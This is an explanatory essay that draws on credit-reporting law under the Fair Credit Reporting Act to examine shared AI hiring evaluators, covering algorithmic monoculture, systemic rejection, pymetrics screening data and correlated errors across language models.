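# What credit bureau regulation teaches about AI evaluators shared by many organisations

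## Credit bureaus and AI evaluators: who does what

A credit bureau is a company that collects information on how people borrow and repay, keeps a file on each person, and sells reports from those files to lenders, landlords, insurers and employers. The United States has regulated credit bureaus since the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, which also covers companies that check criminal records, rental histories and past jobs. The Act calls all these companies consumer reporting agencies. They sell consumer reports, which contain information about a person that someone uses, or expects to use, to decide whether that person qualifies for credit, insurance, employment or something similar.

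Organisations now also use artificial intelligence to judge people. An employer may have software read and rank every application before a recruiter sees any, and other employers may use the same software. A credit file and a ranking program can both be a shared evaluator, meaning a model, score or database that several independent organisations use to judge people. When a shared evaluator is wrong about someone, the mistake can affect that person's application to any organisation that uses it. Credit bureaus have had legal duties of accuracy, notice and correction for more than fifty years, so they are the obvious precedent for anyone who wants to put similar duties on the makers of AI.

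### From a bank's ledger to a loan decision

Suppose that Ruth has a credit card and wants a loan to buy a car. Her card issuer is a furnisher, a business that supplies information to consumer reporting agencies such as credit bureaus. Each month it sends the bureaus an electronic file with the balance, credit limit and payment status of its card accounts, including Ruth's. No law requires this. Lenders furnish data partly because they want to see each other's data, and partly because borrowers pay more reliably when other lenders will see their late payments, according to *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), a study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. Some accounts are reported only after the borrower has failed to pay, typically when the debt passes to a collector.

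The bureau then has to work out which Ruth the record belongs to. It compares the name, address, date of birth and Social Security number with the files it already holds. People and furnishers make mistakes in all of these, relatives share names and addresses, and there is no outside register to settle a doubtful match. In 2012 each of the three nationwide bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) held files on more than 200 million adults and received monthly updates on 1.3 billion accounts from about 10,000 furnishers. The ten biggest furnishers supplied more than half of those accounts. Ruth's file contains her accounts, identifying details, any debts in collection, public records such as a bankruptcy, and a list of those who have looked at the file, but not her income or savings.

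At the car dealer's, the lender sends Ruth's details to a bureau and almost at once gets back a report and usually a credit score. The lender pays for both and picks the scoring model. In 2012 Fair Isaac Corporation, the maker of the FICO score, offered 49 models. The most common scores rank people by how likely they are to fall 90 days behind on a new loan within two years. A single entry in the report can lower a score a lot. In an example the CFPB took from FICO, one card payment 30 days late takes 90 to 110 points off a score of 780, on a scale from 300 to 850.

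The lender decides whether to grant Ruth the loan. It corresponds to the deployer, the organisation that uses an evaluator to decide about people (the Act calls it the "user"). If it grants the loan, it will probably report Ruth's payments to the bureaus, since most furnishers of credit data also buy reports. If it refuses because of the report, it must tell her. *Consumer Reporting Agencies* (2019), a study by GAO, the audit office of Congress, points out that people may not know their file contains an error until they receive such a notice.

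Employers get a trimmed report. If a hospital asks one of the three bureaus about Ruth, the report leaves out her date of birth and credit score. To check her criminal record, degree and previous jobs, the hospital would go to a background-check company, which is also a consumer reporting agency.

### From a general model to a shortlist

Now Ruth applies for a job at that hospital, which screens applicants with AI. This chain starts with a foundation model provider, a company that trains a general-purpose AI model on which others build products. The model might be a large language model, which has learned from huge quantities of text to produce text in answer to a request. Next comes a screening vendor, a company that sells deployers a product for scoring, ranking or checking people. The vendor pays for access to the model, builds hiring software around it and sells the software to the hospital.

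When Ruth uploads her résumé, the vendor's software sends the model a request containing the job description, the criteria, instructions on the format of the answer, and the résumé. The model returns an answer, which might be a number with a few lines of reasons. The software uses these answers to rank all the applicants, and a recruiter starts at the top of the list. If Ruth is ninetieth out of two hundred, perhaps nobody at the hospital will read her résumé.

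Real vendors depart from this sketch in both directions. Eightfold AI uses its own language model, so it fills two places in the chain. Two rejected applicants allege in a lawsuit, described by the law firm Fox Rothschild, that Eightfold combines what a candidate submits with data from employers' personnel systems and public sources, infers traits such as attitudes and aptitudes, and gives the employer a "Match Score" from 0 to 5 for how likely the candidate is to succeed. A vendor that works like this holds something close to a bureau's file. Another vendor might pass each résumé to somebody else's model and keep almost nothing. Whether the FCRA covers either of them depends on its legal test for a consumer reporting agency, which includes whether a company regularly assembles or evaluates information on people in order to report to others.

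### Where the chains match and where they part

Ruth is not the customer in either chain. She did not choose the bureau or the model, does not pay for either, and cannot switch to another. GAO observes that people generally have no say in which agencies hold their data and no legal right to have their records deleted. The lender and the hospital pay, so evaluators compete to please them. This gives evaluators some reason to be accurate, because a lender that turns away a good borrower loses money. The FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency that has enforced the Act from the start) made this point to a Senate subcommittee in 2013. But a mistake hurts Ruth more than the lender, which loses only one customer among thousands when she loses the car. And if the next lender buys from the same bureau, or the next hospital from the same vendor, she may lose out again for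 the same reason.

A credit bureau keeps a standing file on each named person, and every report it sells on Ruth comes from her file. If someone corrects an error in it, that bureau's later reports should be right. A general-purpose model usually has no such file. It has learned patterns from text, and a nurse who has never been in the news will normally have left nothing in it that anyone could look up under her name. The model reads her résumé afresh at each request. If two hospitals use software that runs on the same model, they share a way of reading her résumé, and nobody can correct that as they would an entry in a file. The provider also may not know that its model is being used in a hiring decision, since it sells the same model to people who want help with letters or computer code. A bureau has to know what a report is for, because the Act lets it release reports only for certain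 purposes.

A record, a score and a judgement are different things. A record is a claim that something happened, for example that Ruth's March payment came thirty days late. It is either true or false, and a bank statement can show which. A score is a number that a formula computes from records. The formula may be applied correctly to a false record. Even if all the records are true, the score may still mislead about Ruth, because it describes how people with files like hers have tended to behave. Two formulas can give her different scores from the same file without either containing an error.

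A judgement is an opinion on how well she suits some purpose, for instance that she is a weak fit for this ward, and no document can settle it. A judgement can be expressed as a number. Eightfold's alleged Match Score, which is said to weigh such things as "hireability" and the similarity of company cultures, looks much like a credit score from outside. But a credit score predicts default, which lenders can later count. "Fit" is harder to test, though an employer could at least check whether the people it hired did well.

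The Act's correction process mainly covers records, because people dispute items in a file. Scores were a poor fit for this process long before language models. In May 2003, the FTC testified to the Senate banking committee that people had a right to know everything in their files except their risk scores (*The Fair Credit Reporting Act*, 2003). Amendments later that year let people obtain a credit score for a fee.

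### Why Congress acted, and what it added later

Credit bureaus began in the late 1800s as lists of people who had not paid local merchants. Consumer borrowing grew from under $6 billion in 1945 to more than $116 billion in 1969, and the bureaus grew with it. By the late 1960s they had files on more than 110 million people. Many bureaus kept their files on index cards, updated them irregularly and never threw them away. Their contracts forbade lenders to show a report to the person it described, and anyone who found an error had no way to challenge it.

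A television programme made this a scandal. CBS News invented a company, rented a mailbox for it, and wrote to twenty credit bureaus asking for reports on people whose names it had taken at random from telephone books. Ten bureaus sent the reports. The broadcast, in March 1969, cut between these events and an official of the bureaus' trade association explaining that only legitimate lenders could get reports. *The Fair Credit Reporting Act* (1971), a note in the *Duke Law Journal*, describes the episode and gives the Senate banking committee's list of problems. People could not tell that a report had harmed them, could not see their files and had trouble getting errors corrected. Bureaus were careless with confidential information, collected gossip about private lives and did not keep public record information up to date. An old bad mark could also count against someone who had long since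 changed their behaviour.

Senator William Proxmire's Fair Credit Reporting Act passed in October 1970, attached to an unrelated bill on secret foreign bank accounts, and took effect the following April. Its statement of purpose in the U.S. Code is a compromise that requires consumer reporting agencies to meet "the needs of commerce" for information in a way that is fair to the consumer.

The 1970 Act put nearly all its duties on the agencies. Users had to give certain notices, and furnishers had no duties, although a false record often starts with them. In 1996, Congress required furnishers to attend to accuracy and look into disputes. The same amendments gave agencies 30 days to finish a reinvestigation, the check they must make when a person disputes an item. They also restricted the return of deleted items to a file and required employers to get a person's consent before obtaining a report.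 Amendments in 2003 dealt mostly with identity theft, but they also gave everyone a free report each year from each nationwide bureau and let people take a dispute straight to the furnisher. Both sets of amendments also disadvantaged consumers by overriding some state laws, as the privacy group EPIC notes in *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*.

### The duties and their enforcers

The CFPB summarised most of the duties that bear on hiring in *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (2024), a circular that its new leadership has since rescinded. The statute behind the circular has not changed. Its main duties are these:

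- An agency may release a report only to someone with a permissible purpose, such as deciding on a loan, an insurance policy, a tenancy or a job.
- It must follow "reasonable procedures" to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of its reports.
- It must show people their files on request and tell them who has received a report on them in the past year, or the past two years for employment.
- When a person disputes an item, it must reinvestigate, generally within 30 days, and correct or delete whatever is wrong or unverifiable.
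- It must leave out most negative information after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten.
- When it reports public records that could cost someone a job, it must either notify that person or keep strict procedures to ensure that the records are complete and current.
- A furnisher generally may not report what it knows or has reasonable cause to believe is inaccurate, and must investigate disputes.
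- A deployer that takes adverse action because of a report, meaning a denial or other unfavourable decision, must tell the person, name the agency and explain the rights to a free copy and to dispute it.
- An employer must also get permission before it obtains a report, and must hand over a copy before it acts against the person.

Four kinds of enforcer enforce the duties in this list. The FTC can sue agencies, furnishers and deployers, except banks, which have their own regulators. It brought 87 cases in the Act's first four decades, according to its *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011). It has no power to send examiners into a bureau to see how the work is done.

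The CFPB, which Congress created in 2010, writes most of the rules and can sue. It can also examine agencies, but only those that take in more than $7 million a year from consumer reporting. When it set this threshold in 2012, it estimated that 30 of about 410 agencies were above it and that the top six took in about 85 percent of the industry's receipts. Only reporting for financial decisions counts toward the threshold, so a company that reports only on job applicants may escape examination however big it grows. AI hiring products most resemble this part of the market.

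The CFPB is currently using little of its authority. In *The Trump Administration's Plan for Protecting Consumers*, Kroll (2026) found that the agency had brought one enforcement action since President Trump returned to office, which ended in a civil penalty of $1, and had dropped or settled dozens of older cases. Consumers have more to lose from this in credit reporting than in other industries, because credit reporting accounted for over three quarters of the complaints the CFPB received in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus* (2023).

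State attorneys general can also enforce the Act after notifying the federal agencies, and a few states supervise bureaus under their own laws. Maine examines certain consumer reporting agencies every two years. In February 2026, the National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, urged California's financial regulator to begin examinations too, arguing that the CFPB had been "sidelined".

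A person can sue without any agency's consent, either for actual losses or, if the violation was wilful, for damages of $100 to $1,000 without proof of loss. That amount is hardly worth a lawyer's time in a single case, but it adds up to a serious sum in a class action with thousands of people who have the same complaint. A person can sue a furnisher only after the furnisher has had the chance to reinvestigate and fix the mistake.

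## How one evaluator turns many decisions into one

### The arithmetic of repeated rejection

Suppose that Ruth applies to ten hospitals and that each rejects 40% of its applicants. If their decisions are statistically independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000. But suppose that all ten hospitals follow a single verdict from the same software. If the first rejects her, so will the other nine, so the chance of ten rejections is 40%, or 4,000 in 10,000.

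Systemic rejection means that every decision-maker a person applied to rejects them. If a person applies to k deployers and each rejects with probability r, independent decisions lead to systemic rejection with probability r^k, which is called the baseline of independence. The probability rises to r when all the deployers share one verdict.

The average applicant gets four rejections in both cases. Almost everyone gets some rejections and some acceptances when the hospitals decide separately, but when they all follow the same evaluator, 4,000 people get ten rejections and 6,000 get none.

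Most markets probably lie somewhere in between. Let c be the chance that all k decisions copy one verdict, and suppose that otherwise they are independent. The probability of systemic rejection is then

c·r + (1 − c)·r^k

With c = 0.1, Ruth's risk is about 4%, nearly 400 times the baseline. Almost all of it comes from c·r, which does not depend on how many places she applies to. More applications soon stop helping her:

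| Hospitals Ruth applies to | Independent decisions | Partial sharing (c = 0.1) | One shared verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 18.4% | 40% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 4.0% | 40% |
| 20 | 0.000001% | 4.0% | 40% |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not fitted to data, but they resemble some that *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports from a real vendor.

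The risk is lower when only some hospitals share the software. If three of the ten use it and the other seven judge for themselves, Ruth faces eight separate verdicts, and her risk of being rejected by all ten is 0.4^8, or 0.07%. If nine share it and one does not, she faces two verdicts and her risk is 16%, compared with 40% if all ten share it. The danger therefore depends more on how many separate verdicts an applicant can get than on the vendor's market share.

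The baseline also assumes that every applicant has the same chance at each hospital, which is never true. Suppose half of the applicants have a 20% chance of rejection at each hospital, and the other half, whose applications are weaker, have a 60% chance. The average rejection rate is still 40% and the hospitals share no evaluator, but systemic rejection rises to 0.3%, nearly thirty times the baseline. Employers can also share a prejudice. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. So a systemic rejection rate above r^k shows that decisions are correlated, but attributing the correlation to a shared evaluator requires further evidence.

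### Why employers may share an evaluator and hire worse

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can lower the quality of hiring even when the algorithm is better than the recruiters it replaces. The common software may therefore shut out people like Ruth without reducing employers' mistakes overall.

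In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have the candidates ranked by its own recruiter or by an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the recruiters make their mistakes independently. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, whichever goes second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own recruiter, it would usually get that recruiter's first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill. It can hire the top two people from one ranking, or hire the top person, meet again to rank everybody afresh, and hire the highest-ranked person left. In several standard models of how rankings go wrong, the committee should meet again, because when two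 equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list is on average better than the second name on it.

The proof also needs a condition about rivals, which is that a firm choosing second does better if the other firm used a less accurate ranking, since a careless rival leaves better people behind. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Start with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a recruiter. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather use its own recruiter, for the committee's reason.
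2. Improve the algorithm until this firm no longer cares which of the two it uses.
3. At that point, the firm does as well with the algorithm as it would with its recruiter against a rival that has the algorithm. But it would do better still with its recruiter if the rival also used one, because the rival would then leave better people behind. The same holds for the other firm, so both would gain if neither used the algorithm.
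4. Improve the algorithm very slightly more. Now each firm prefers it whatever the other does, and both still hire worse than they would with two recruiters.

Kleinberg and Raghavan liken this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer because every driver has a reason to take it. Similarly, no employer can gain by giving up the shared algorithm alone, so employers' wish for accurate tools will not always protect them from the harm of sharing one.

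The known losses are small, however. In one example with three candidates, the firms lose about 4% of the total quality of their hires. In another with three firms, each gets an average of 0.551 instead of 0.552, on a scale from 0 to 1. One standard model of ranking errors produces no loss, and an algorithm far more accurate than the recruiters improves hiring even if every firm uses it. Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when firms choose their own evaluators, the best possible total quality is at most twice what they end up with. The proof assumes, roughly, that every evaluator is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If evaluators can violate this assumption without limit, for example through a systematic bias, the loss can also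 grow without limit.

The firms make worse hires because they discard information that a shared evaluator could in principle keep. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market of 1,000 candidates in which all firms used the average of the estimates they would otherwise have made separately. These firms hired slightly better people than firms that each relied on their own estimate, and clearly better people than firms that shared a single estimate. But producing all those estimates would cost money, and employers often buy screening software to avoid that expense.

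### Whether shared parts produce shared verdicts

Employers that buy different products may still get similar verdicts if the products have parts in common. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this outcome homogenization, defined as individuals or groups getting negative outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. The paper measures it by dividing the observed rate of failure everywhere by the rate expected if the decisions were independent. A value of 1 means the two rates are equal. For Ruth's ten hospitals, the value is about 380 with partial sharing and about 3,800 with one verdict. The value can be very large even when few people are affected, because the expected rate is so small, so the observed rate matters too.

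Their component-sharing hypothesis was that systems with common components, such as training data or a foundation model, will fail the same people more often. To test the effect of sharing training data, they used credit and census datasets to build several models that predicted different things about the same people, such as whether a person had a job and whether they had health insurance. In one set-up, all the models learned from the same sample of records, and in the other, each learned from its own sample from the same source. Sharing a sample generally, though not always, made the models fail the same individuals more often. The error rates were almost identical in the two set-ups, so checking only each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference. The effect was much weaker for racial groups than for individuals, so an audit for group bias could miss it too.

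The results for foundation models were mixed. One test used CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Bommasani and colleagues expected the classifiers based on CLIP to be the most homogeneous, but those built from scratch, which shared no foundation model, were more so. They guessed that CLIP's much broader training had kept the classifiers based on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

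A test with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, fitted the hypothesis better. Outcomes were more homogeneous when the researchers left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of it than when they retrained the whole model for each task. But a method that changed less than 0.1% of the model gave about the same result as retraining all of it, so how much of the model the tasks share does not predict how far verdicts will agree. Each task used different texts, so the researchers could compare outcomes for men and women but could not follow individuals.

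These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the failures were wrong labels on photographs and texts rather than rejections, and the models were tiny by today's standards. A screening vendor can now send résumés to a large model without altering it. This most resembles the set-up in which the researchers left the foundation model unchanged, which produced more homogeneous outcomes than retraining in both tests. But vendors also write their own instructions and criteria, and the 2022 experiments did not measure how much variety these restore.

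### From a foolish rejection to a wrongful one

So far this has been about how often people fail everywhere. Whether anyone wrongs them is a separate question, which the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman took up in 2022. Their starting point is the complaint that an algorithm's decision was arbitrary. A model may, for instance, learn an accident of its training data. If the few graduates of Williams College in the data happened to default on their loans, the model may mark down everyone who went there. Creel and Hellman's argument has five premises:

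1. A selection method is arbitrary if it serves the deployer's own aims worse than another method it could have used.
2. Deployers do not owe it to applicants to pursue their own aims well. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but this alone does not wrong the people it passes over.
3. When many deployers use the same tool, or tools that learned from the same data, its quirks exclude the same people across much of a sector.
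4. Exclusion from much of the market for jobs or credit does serious harm to a person's life, and such harm needs a justification.
5. An arbitrary tool has no justification, since it does not even serve the deployer well.

So the same arbitrariness can violate no one's rights at one firm but be wrong across a sector. The second premise is less harsh than it sounds, because Creel and Hellman agree that an employer who rejects people for their race wrongs them, and that one who advertises certain criteria and then ignores them may wrong applicants too. But the wrong is the discrimination or the broken promise, which even a perfectly efficient employer could commit.

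The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Creel and Hellman defend it only briefly, noting that theories of justice that prioritise freedom, people's capacities or equal standing all support it. The premise also extends the argument to tools that aren't arbitrary. A tool that predicts well gives the deployer some justification, but perhaps not enough if it keeps a person out of nearly every job. Creel and Hellman therefore want to make decisions less uniform, for instance by adding some randomness, rather than rely on making the tool more accurate.

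It is less clear who owes the justification. Under the second premise, each hospital is allowed to reject Ruth, and it might not know what software the other hospitals use. The vendor knows, but it has not rejected anybody. Credit bureau law offers one answer by placing duties on both the company that supplies the reports and those who act on them.

### If the number of jobs is fixed

A serious objection to all this is that ten hospitals with 6,000 posts between them will hire 6,000 people whatever software they use. If one shared verdict rejects 40% of the 10,000 applicants, the hospitals fill their posts and 4,000 people are left without a job. If the hospitals decided independently and each still rejected 40%, 9,999 people would get at least one offer, but there would be no posts for 3,999 of them. To make offers to only 6,000 people, each hospital would have to reject about 91% of applicants.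 The chance of being rejected by all ten would then be 0.912 to the tenth power, or about 0.4, so 4,000 people would still be left without a job. As Hedden and Raghavan point out, anyone who compares the two systems at the same pass mark is implicitly assuming that there are more jobs when evaluators differ.

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) models this for a market with many firms. Each applicant has a true value, but firms see only an estimate, which is the true value plus a random error. Firms with a shared evaluator all see the same estimate, while firms with separate evaluators each see their own. Every firm sets a cutoff that just fills its posts, and applicants take the offer they like best. The number of people hired is the same in both cases, but an applicant with separate estimates needs only one above the cutoff to get an offer, so the cutoff has to be higher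 than when all firms share one estimate.

A shared evaluator helps applicants in two ways. Anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm, so everyone who finds a job gets their first choice. Sending more applications also gives no advantage, because every firm sees the same estimate. With separate evaluators, each application is another chance at a lucky score, which favours people who can afford to send many. Peng and Garg note that applying to a single American college could cost up to $100, and that students who sent fifteen or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have gone to a private high school.

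When firms share an evaluator, a strong applicant who gets an unlucky low score is rejected everywhere, and a weaker applicant gets the job. If many firms use separate evaluators instead, a strong applicant will almost certainly impress at least one of them, so the firms together hire nearly all the best people even though each firm judges poorly. Separate evaluators have this advantage only if very large errors are rare. If such errors are common enough, firms with separate evaluators choose almost at random, because the highest score is then a poor guide to the applicant's ability.

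Peng and Garg also simulated markets using census records from Texas and 50 sets of five real prediction models. In 47 of the sets, five firms picked better applicants when each used a different model than when they all shared any one of the models. With records from California, this happened in only 19 of the 50 sets. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is not reliable.

So when the number of jobs is fixed, the objection holds against the claim that a shared evaluator leaves more people without work. It also means that the formula at the start of this section should be read as the chance that every employer would reject a given person if pass marks stay the same, not as a prediction of unemployment.

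Hedden and Raghavan extend the objection to lending, arguing that lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend. This is less convincing, because a bank that gives a credit card to everyone above a certain score does not give Ruth's card to somebody else when it refuses her. It might lower its pass mark later if it had money to spare, but it does not have to. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that even in hiring, firms that all pursue the same candidates may fail to fill some posts.

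The objection also offers little to someone the evaluator has got wrong. If Ruth loses a job because a background check has confused her with a thief, it does not help her that another nurse was hired, and she may lose the next job in the same way. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared evaluator would keep the same people out of work year after year, because any decent algorithm will take account of new qualifications and recent performance. That may be true of an algorithm that reads an up-to-date résumé. But a false entry in a file stays there until it expires or someone removes it, however well Ruth does in the meantime.

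On the other hand, a mistake in one place is easier to find and fix than the same mistake in ten. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about discrimination, which is easier to trace when a single algorithm produces the outcomes. For Ruth, one correction could be enough for all ten hospitals, provided she learns of the mistake and somebody has a duty to fix it.

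## What has been measured in hiring algorithms and language models

### Four million applications through one vendor

The best evidence on shared evaluators in hiring comes from pymetrics, a screening vendor that scored job applicants on how they played online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022 for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Their agreement with pymetrics gave the company no veto over their findings. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. No earlier study had followed the same applicants through the algorithms of several employers.

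Each applicant plays 12 or 16 games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. To build a model for a position, pymetrics takes the game results of at least 50 people who already do that job for the employer, and trains the model to tell them apart from random people in its database. The model then scores each applicant between 0 and 1, with higher scores for those who play more like the employees. Pymetrics recommends applicants who score above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications score below that.

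Bommasani and colleagues count each of these as a rejection, although they could not see what the employers did next. Some employers also had the scores sorted into three or five bands instead of two. Treating these results as rejections is still reasonable, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters could not have read them all.

Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and applicants may play only once in 330 days. If Ruth plays badly because she has a fever, pymetrics will use those results for every application she makes through it in the next eleven months. Its database resembles a credit bureau's file in this respect. Some employers also shared a model. 42 models served positions at more than one employer, and two employers with the same model would give Ruth the same score. But very few people applied to two employers that shared a model, so most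 of the overlap in the data must come from different models that weigh the same game results in similar ways.

### How often every application failed

To find out whether rejections cluster on the same people, Bommasani and colleagues compared the rate of systemic rejection with the rate expected if positions rejected applicants independently, which they calculated from each position's own rejection rate. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If every position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would have got none. Among people who applied to ten, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% under the same assumption. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people. But more than half a million people applied more than once, and the observed rate was above the expected rate for every number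 of applications, so chance cannot explain the gap.

A shared vendor might not explain all of the excess either, since differences between applicants also raise the rate. Bommasani and colleagues therefore made a comparison with an experiment that had no common vendor. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021 and recorded which applications got a call back. The baseline, which assumes that companies decide independently, fits these results well. It predicts that 57.7% of applicants with two applications would hear from nobody, and 58.2% did. For applicants with twenty applications, the predicted figure is 0.4% and the observed figure is 0.5%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of screening by a single vendor.

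This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and his co-authors wrote their applications to be equally attractive, and they generally did not send the same résumé to several employers. To get repeat applicants, Bommasani and colleagues grouped résumés that matched on name, race, gender, age group and a few other traits, and treated each group as one person. These invented people had few lasting strengths or weaknesses that employers could agree about. Real applicants have many, so their rejections might have clustered somewhat even if each employer had used a different vendor. The pymetrics data show that rejections cluster, but they contain no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so we cannot tell how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

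### Why no one failed with every model

An algorithm can assess people for jobs they never applied for, which would be impractical with recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and got results for 939 people. Each person was recommended by at least 52 models, or about 11%. The employers' models probably gave different recommendations from the same game results because pymetrics builds each one to detect a resemblance to a particular group of employees. Someone who plays the games unlike a bank's analysts may play very much like a manufacturer's sales staff.

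So pymetrics does not generally shut people out of every job, although a sample of 939 could miss a group that makes up less than about 0.3% of applicants. But nobody applies for 495 jobs. If the person with only 52 recommendations applied to ten of these positions at random, there would be about a one in three chance that all ten models rejected them. With 25 applications, the chance would still be about 6%.

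People do not pick jobs at random either, so Bommasani and colleagues also simulated a more realistic search. For each person in the sample, they collected the models that had judged that person or anyone who shared a model with them. They then drew at random from these models, which averaged 145 per person. The risk of systemic rejection fell below 0.1% only at 25 applications, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. Since a recommendation only gets an applicant as far as a recruiter, getting an interview might take many more applications.

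In the simulation, the risk kept falling with further applications, though more slowly than under independence. This corrects the formula for partial sharing in the previous section, in which the risk stops falling after a few applications. Further applications help people whom pymetrics has rejected, provided that those applications reach different models.

### Adverse impact that pooled figures hide

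The same records show that a vendor can look fair overall while many of its models are not. American regulators use the term adverse impact when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most selected group's and the gap is too large to put down to chance. Pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The rate for Black applicants is 90% of the rate for white applicants, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result.

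But pooling can cancel out opposite disparities. Suppose one employer recommends 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, while another does the reverse. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two employers, the pooled rates are both 50%, although each employer fails the test. A Black applicant rejected by the first employer benefits from the second employer's preference only if they apply there too.

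Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions, against Asian applicants in 5.32%, and against white applicants in 0.46%. These figures include a statistical correction to limit false positives, because some of the hundreds of positions tested would show adverse impact by chance. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6%.

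The affected positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Recommending Black applicants for these positions at the rate of the most selected group would have advanced another 11,513 applications. The true number may be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the analysis excludes positions where fewer than 30 applicants did.

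Pymetrics tried to remove such disparities from each model it built, and its games contain no names, addresses or schools that might reveal a person's race, but disparities remained. Adverse impact is not illegal in itself, since an employer can defend a test that the job requires, and nobody outside pymetrics knows whether it could have built equally useful models with smaller gaps. The law assesses discrimination job by job, but the official guidance on New York City's hiring audit law appears to let vendors merge data from many employers.

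### Whether language models make the same mistakes

The pymetrics models came from one vendor and scored how applicants played games, so the results may not carry over to software that reads résumés with a large language model. With such software, it also matters whether models from different providers make the same mistakes. No study has yet followed real applicants through several employers' language models, as Bommasani and colleagues did with pymetrics. The evidence instead comes from tests in which researchers give many models the same material.

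Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest of these tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They first used two public leaderboards that record how models answer multiple-choice exam questions. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, each question has three wrong options, so random guessing would produce agreement a third of the time. The models agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

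Having the same provider explained little of this agreement. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on HELM, and 7 points more often on Hugging Face, after allowing for differences such as accuracy. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, so a hospital that bought one as an alternative to the other would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

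Random guessing is a poor standard of independence, though, because some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are more tempting. Even two independent models will fail together more often than their overall accuracy predicts if both struggle with the hard questions, just as a mix of strong and weak applicants raised systemic rejection in the previous section.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. After adjusting for ability and difficulty, they found much smaller correlations between models, some of them slightly negative, from which one might conclude that the models were never very alike.

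But the estimate of a question's difficulty depends on which models are tested. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the method found hardly any correlation between them because it classed the questions they all missed as hard. As the researchers added models from other companies, the difficulty estimates changed and the similarity among OpenAI's models gradually appeared. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement. They concluded that the Hugging Face models do share some errors, because those models cluster by who built them and what they were built on. They could not tell whether the HELM models are independent or so similar that the method fails to detect the similarity.

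This dispute matters less to Ruth than to a statistician. If her résumé is unusual, perhaps because she trained abroad, every model may misread it. Whether we call this a shared flaw in the models or a difficult résumé, a second model is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

### Language models reading résumés

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. They scored a quarter of the 1,800 combinations by hand and treated the difference between a model's score and the human score as the model's error. The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For two models from the same company, the correlation was only 0.02 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The 0.65 is probably too high, because a mistake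 in the human score shifts every model's measured error in the same direction. This affects pairs from the same company just as much, so it does not explain why coming from the same company made so little difference.

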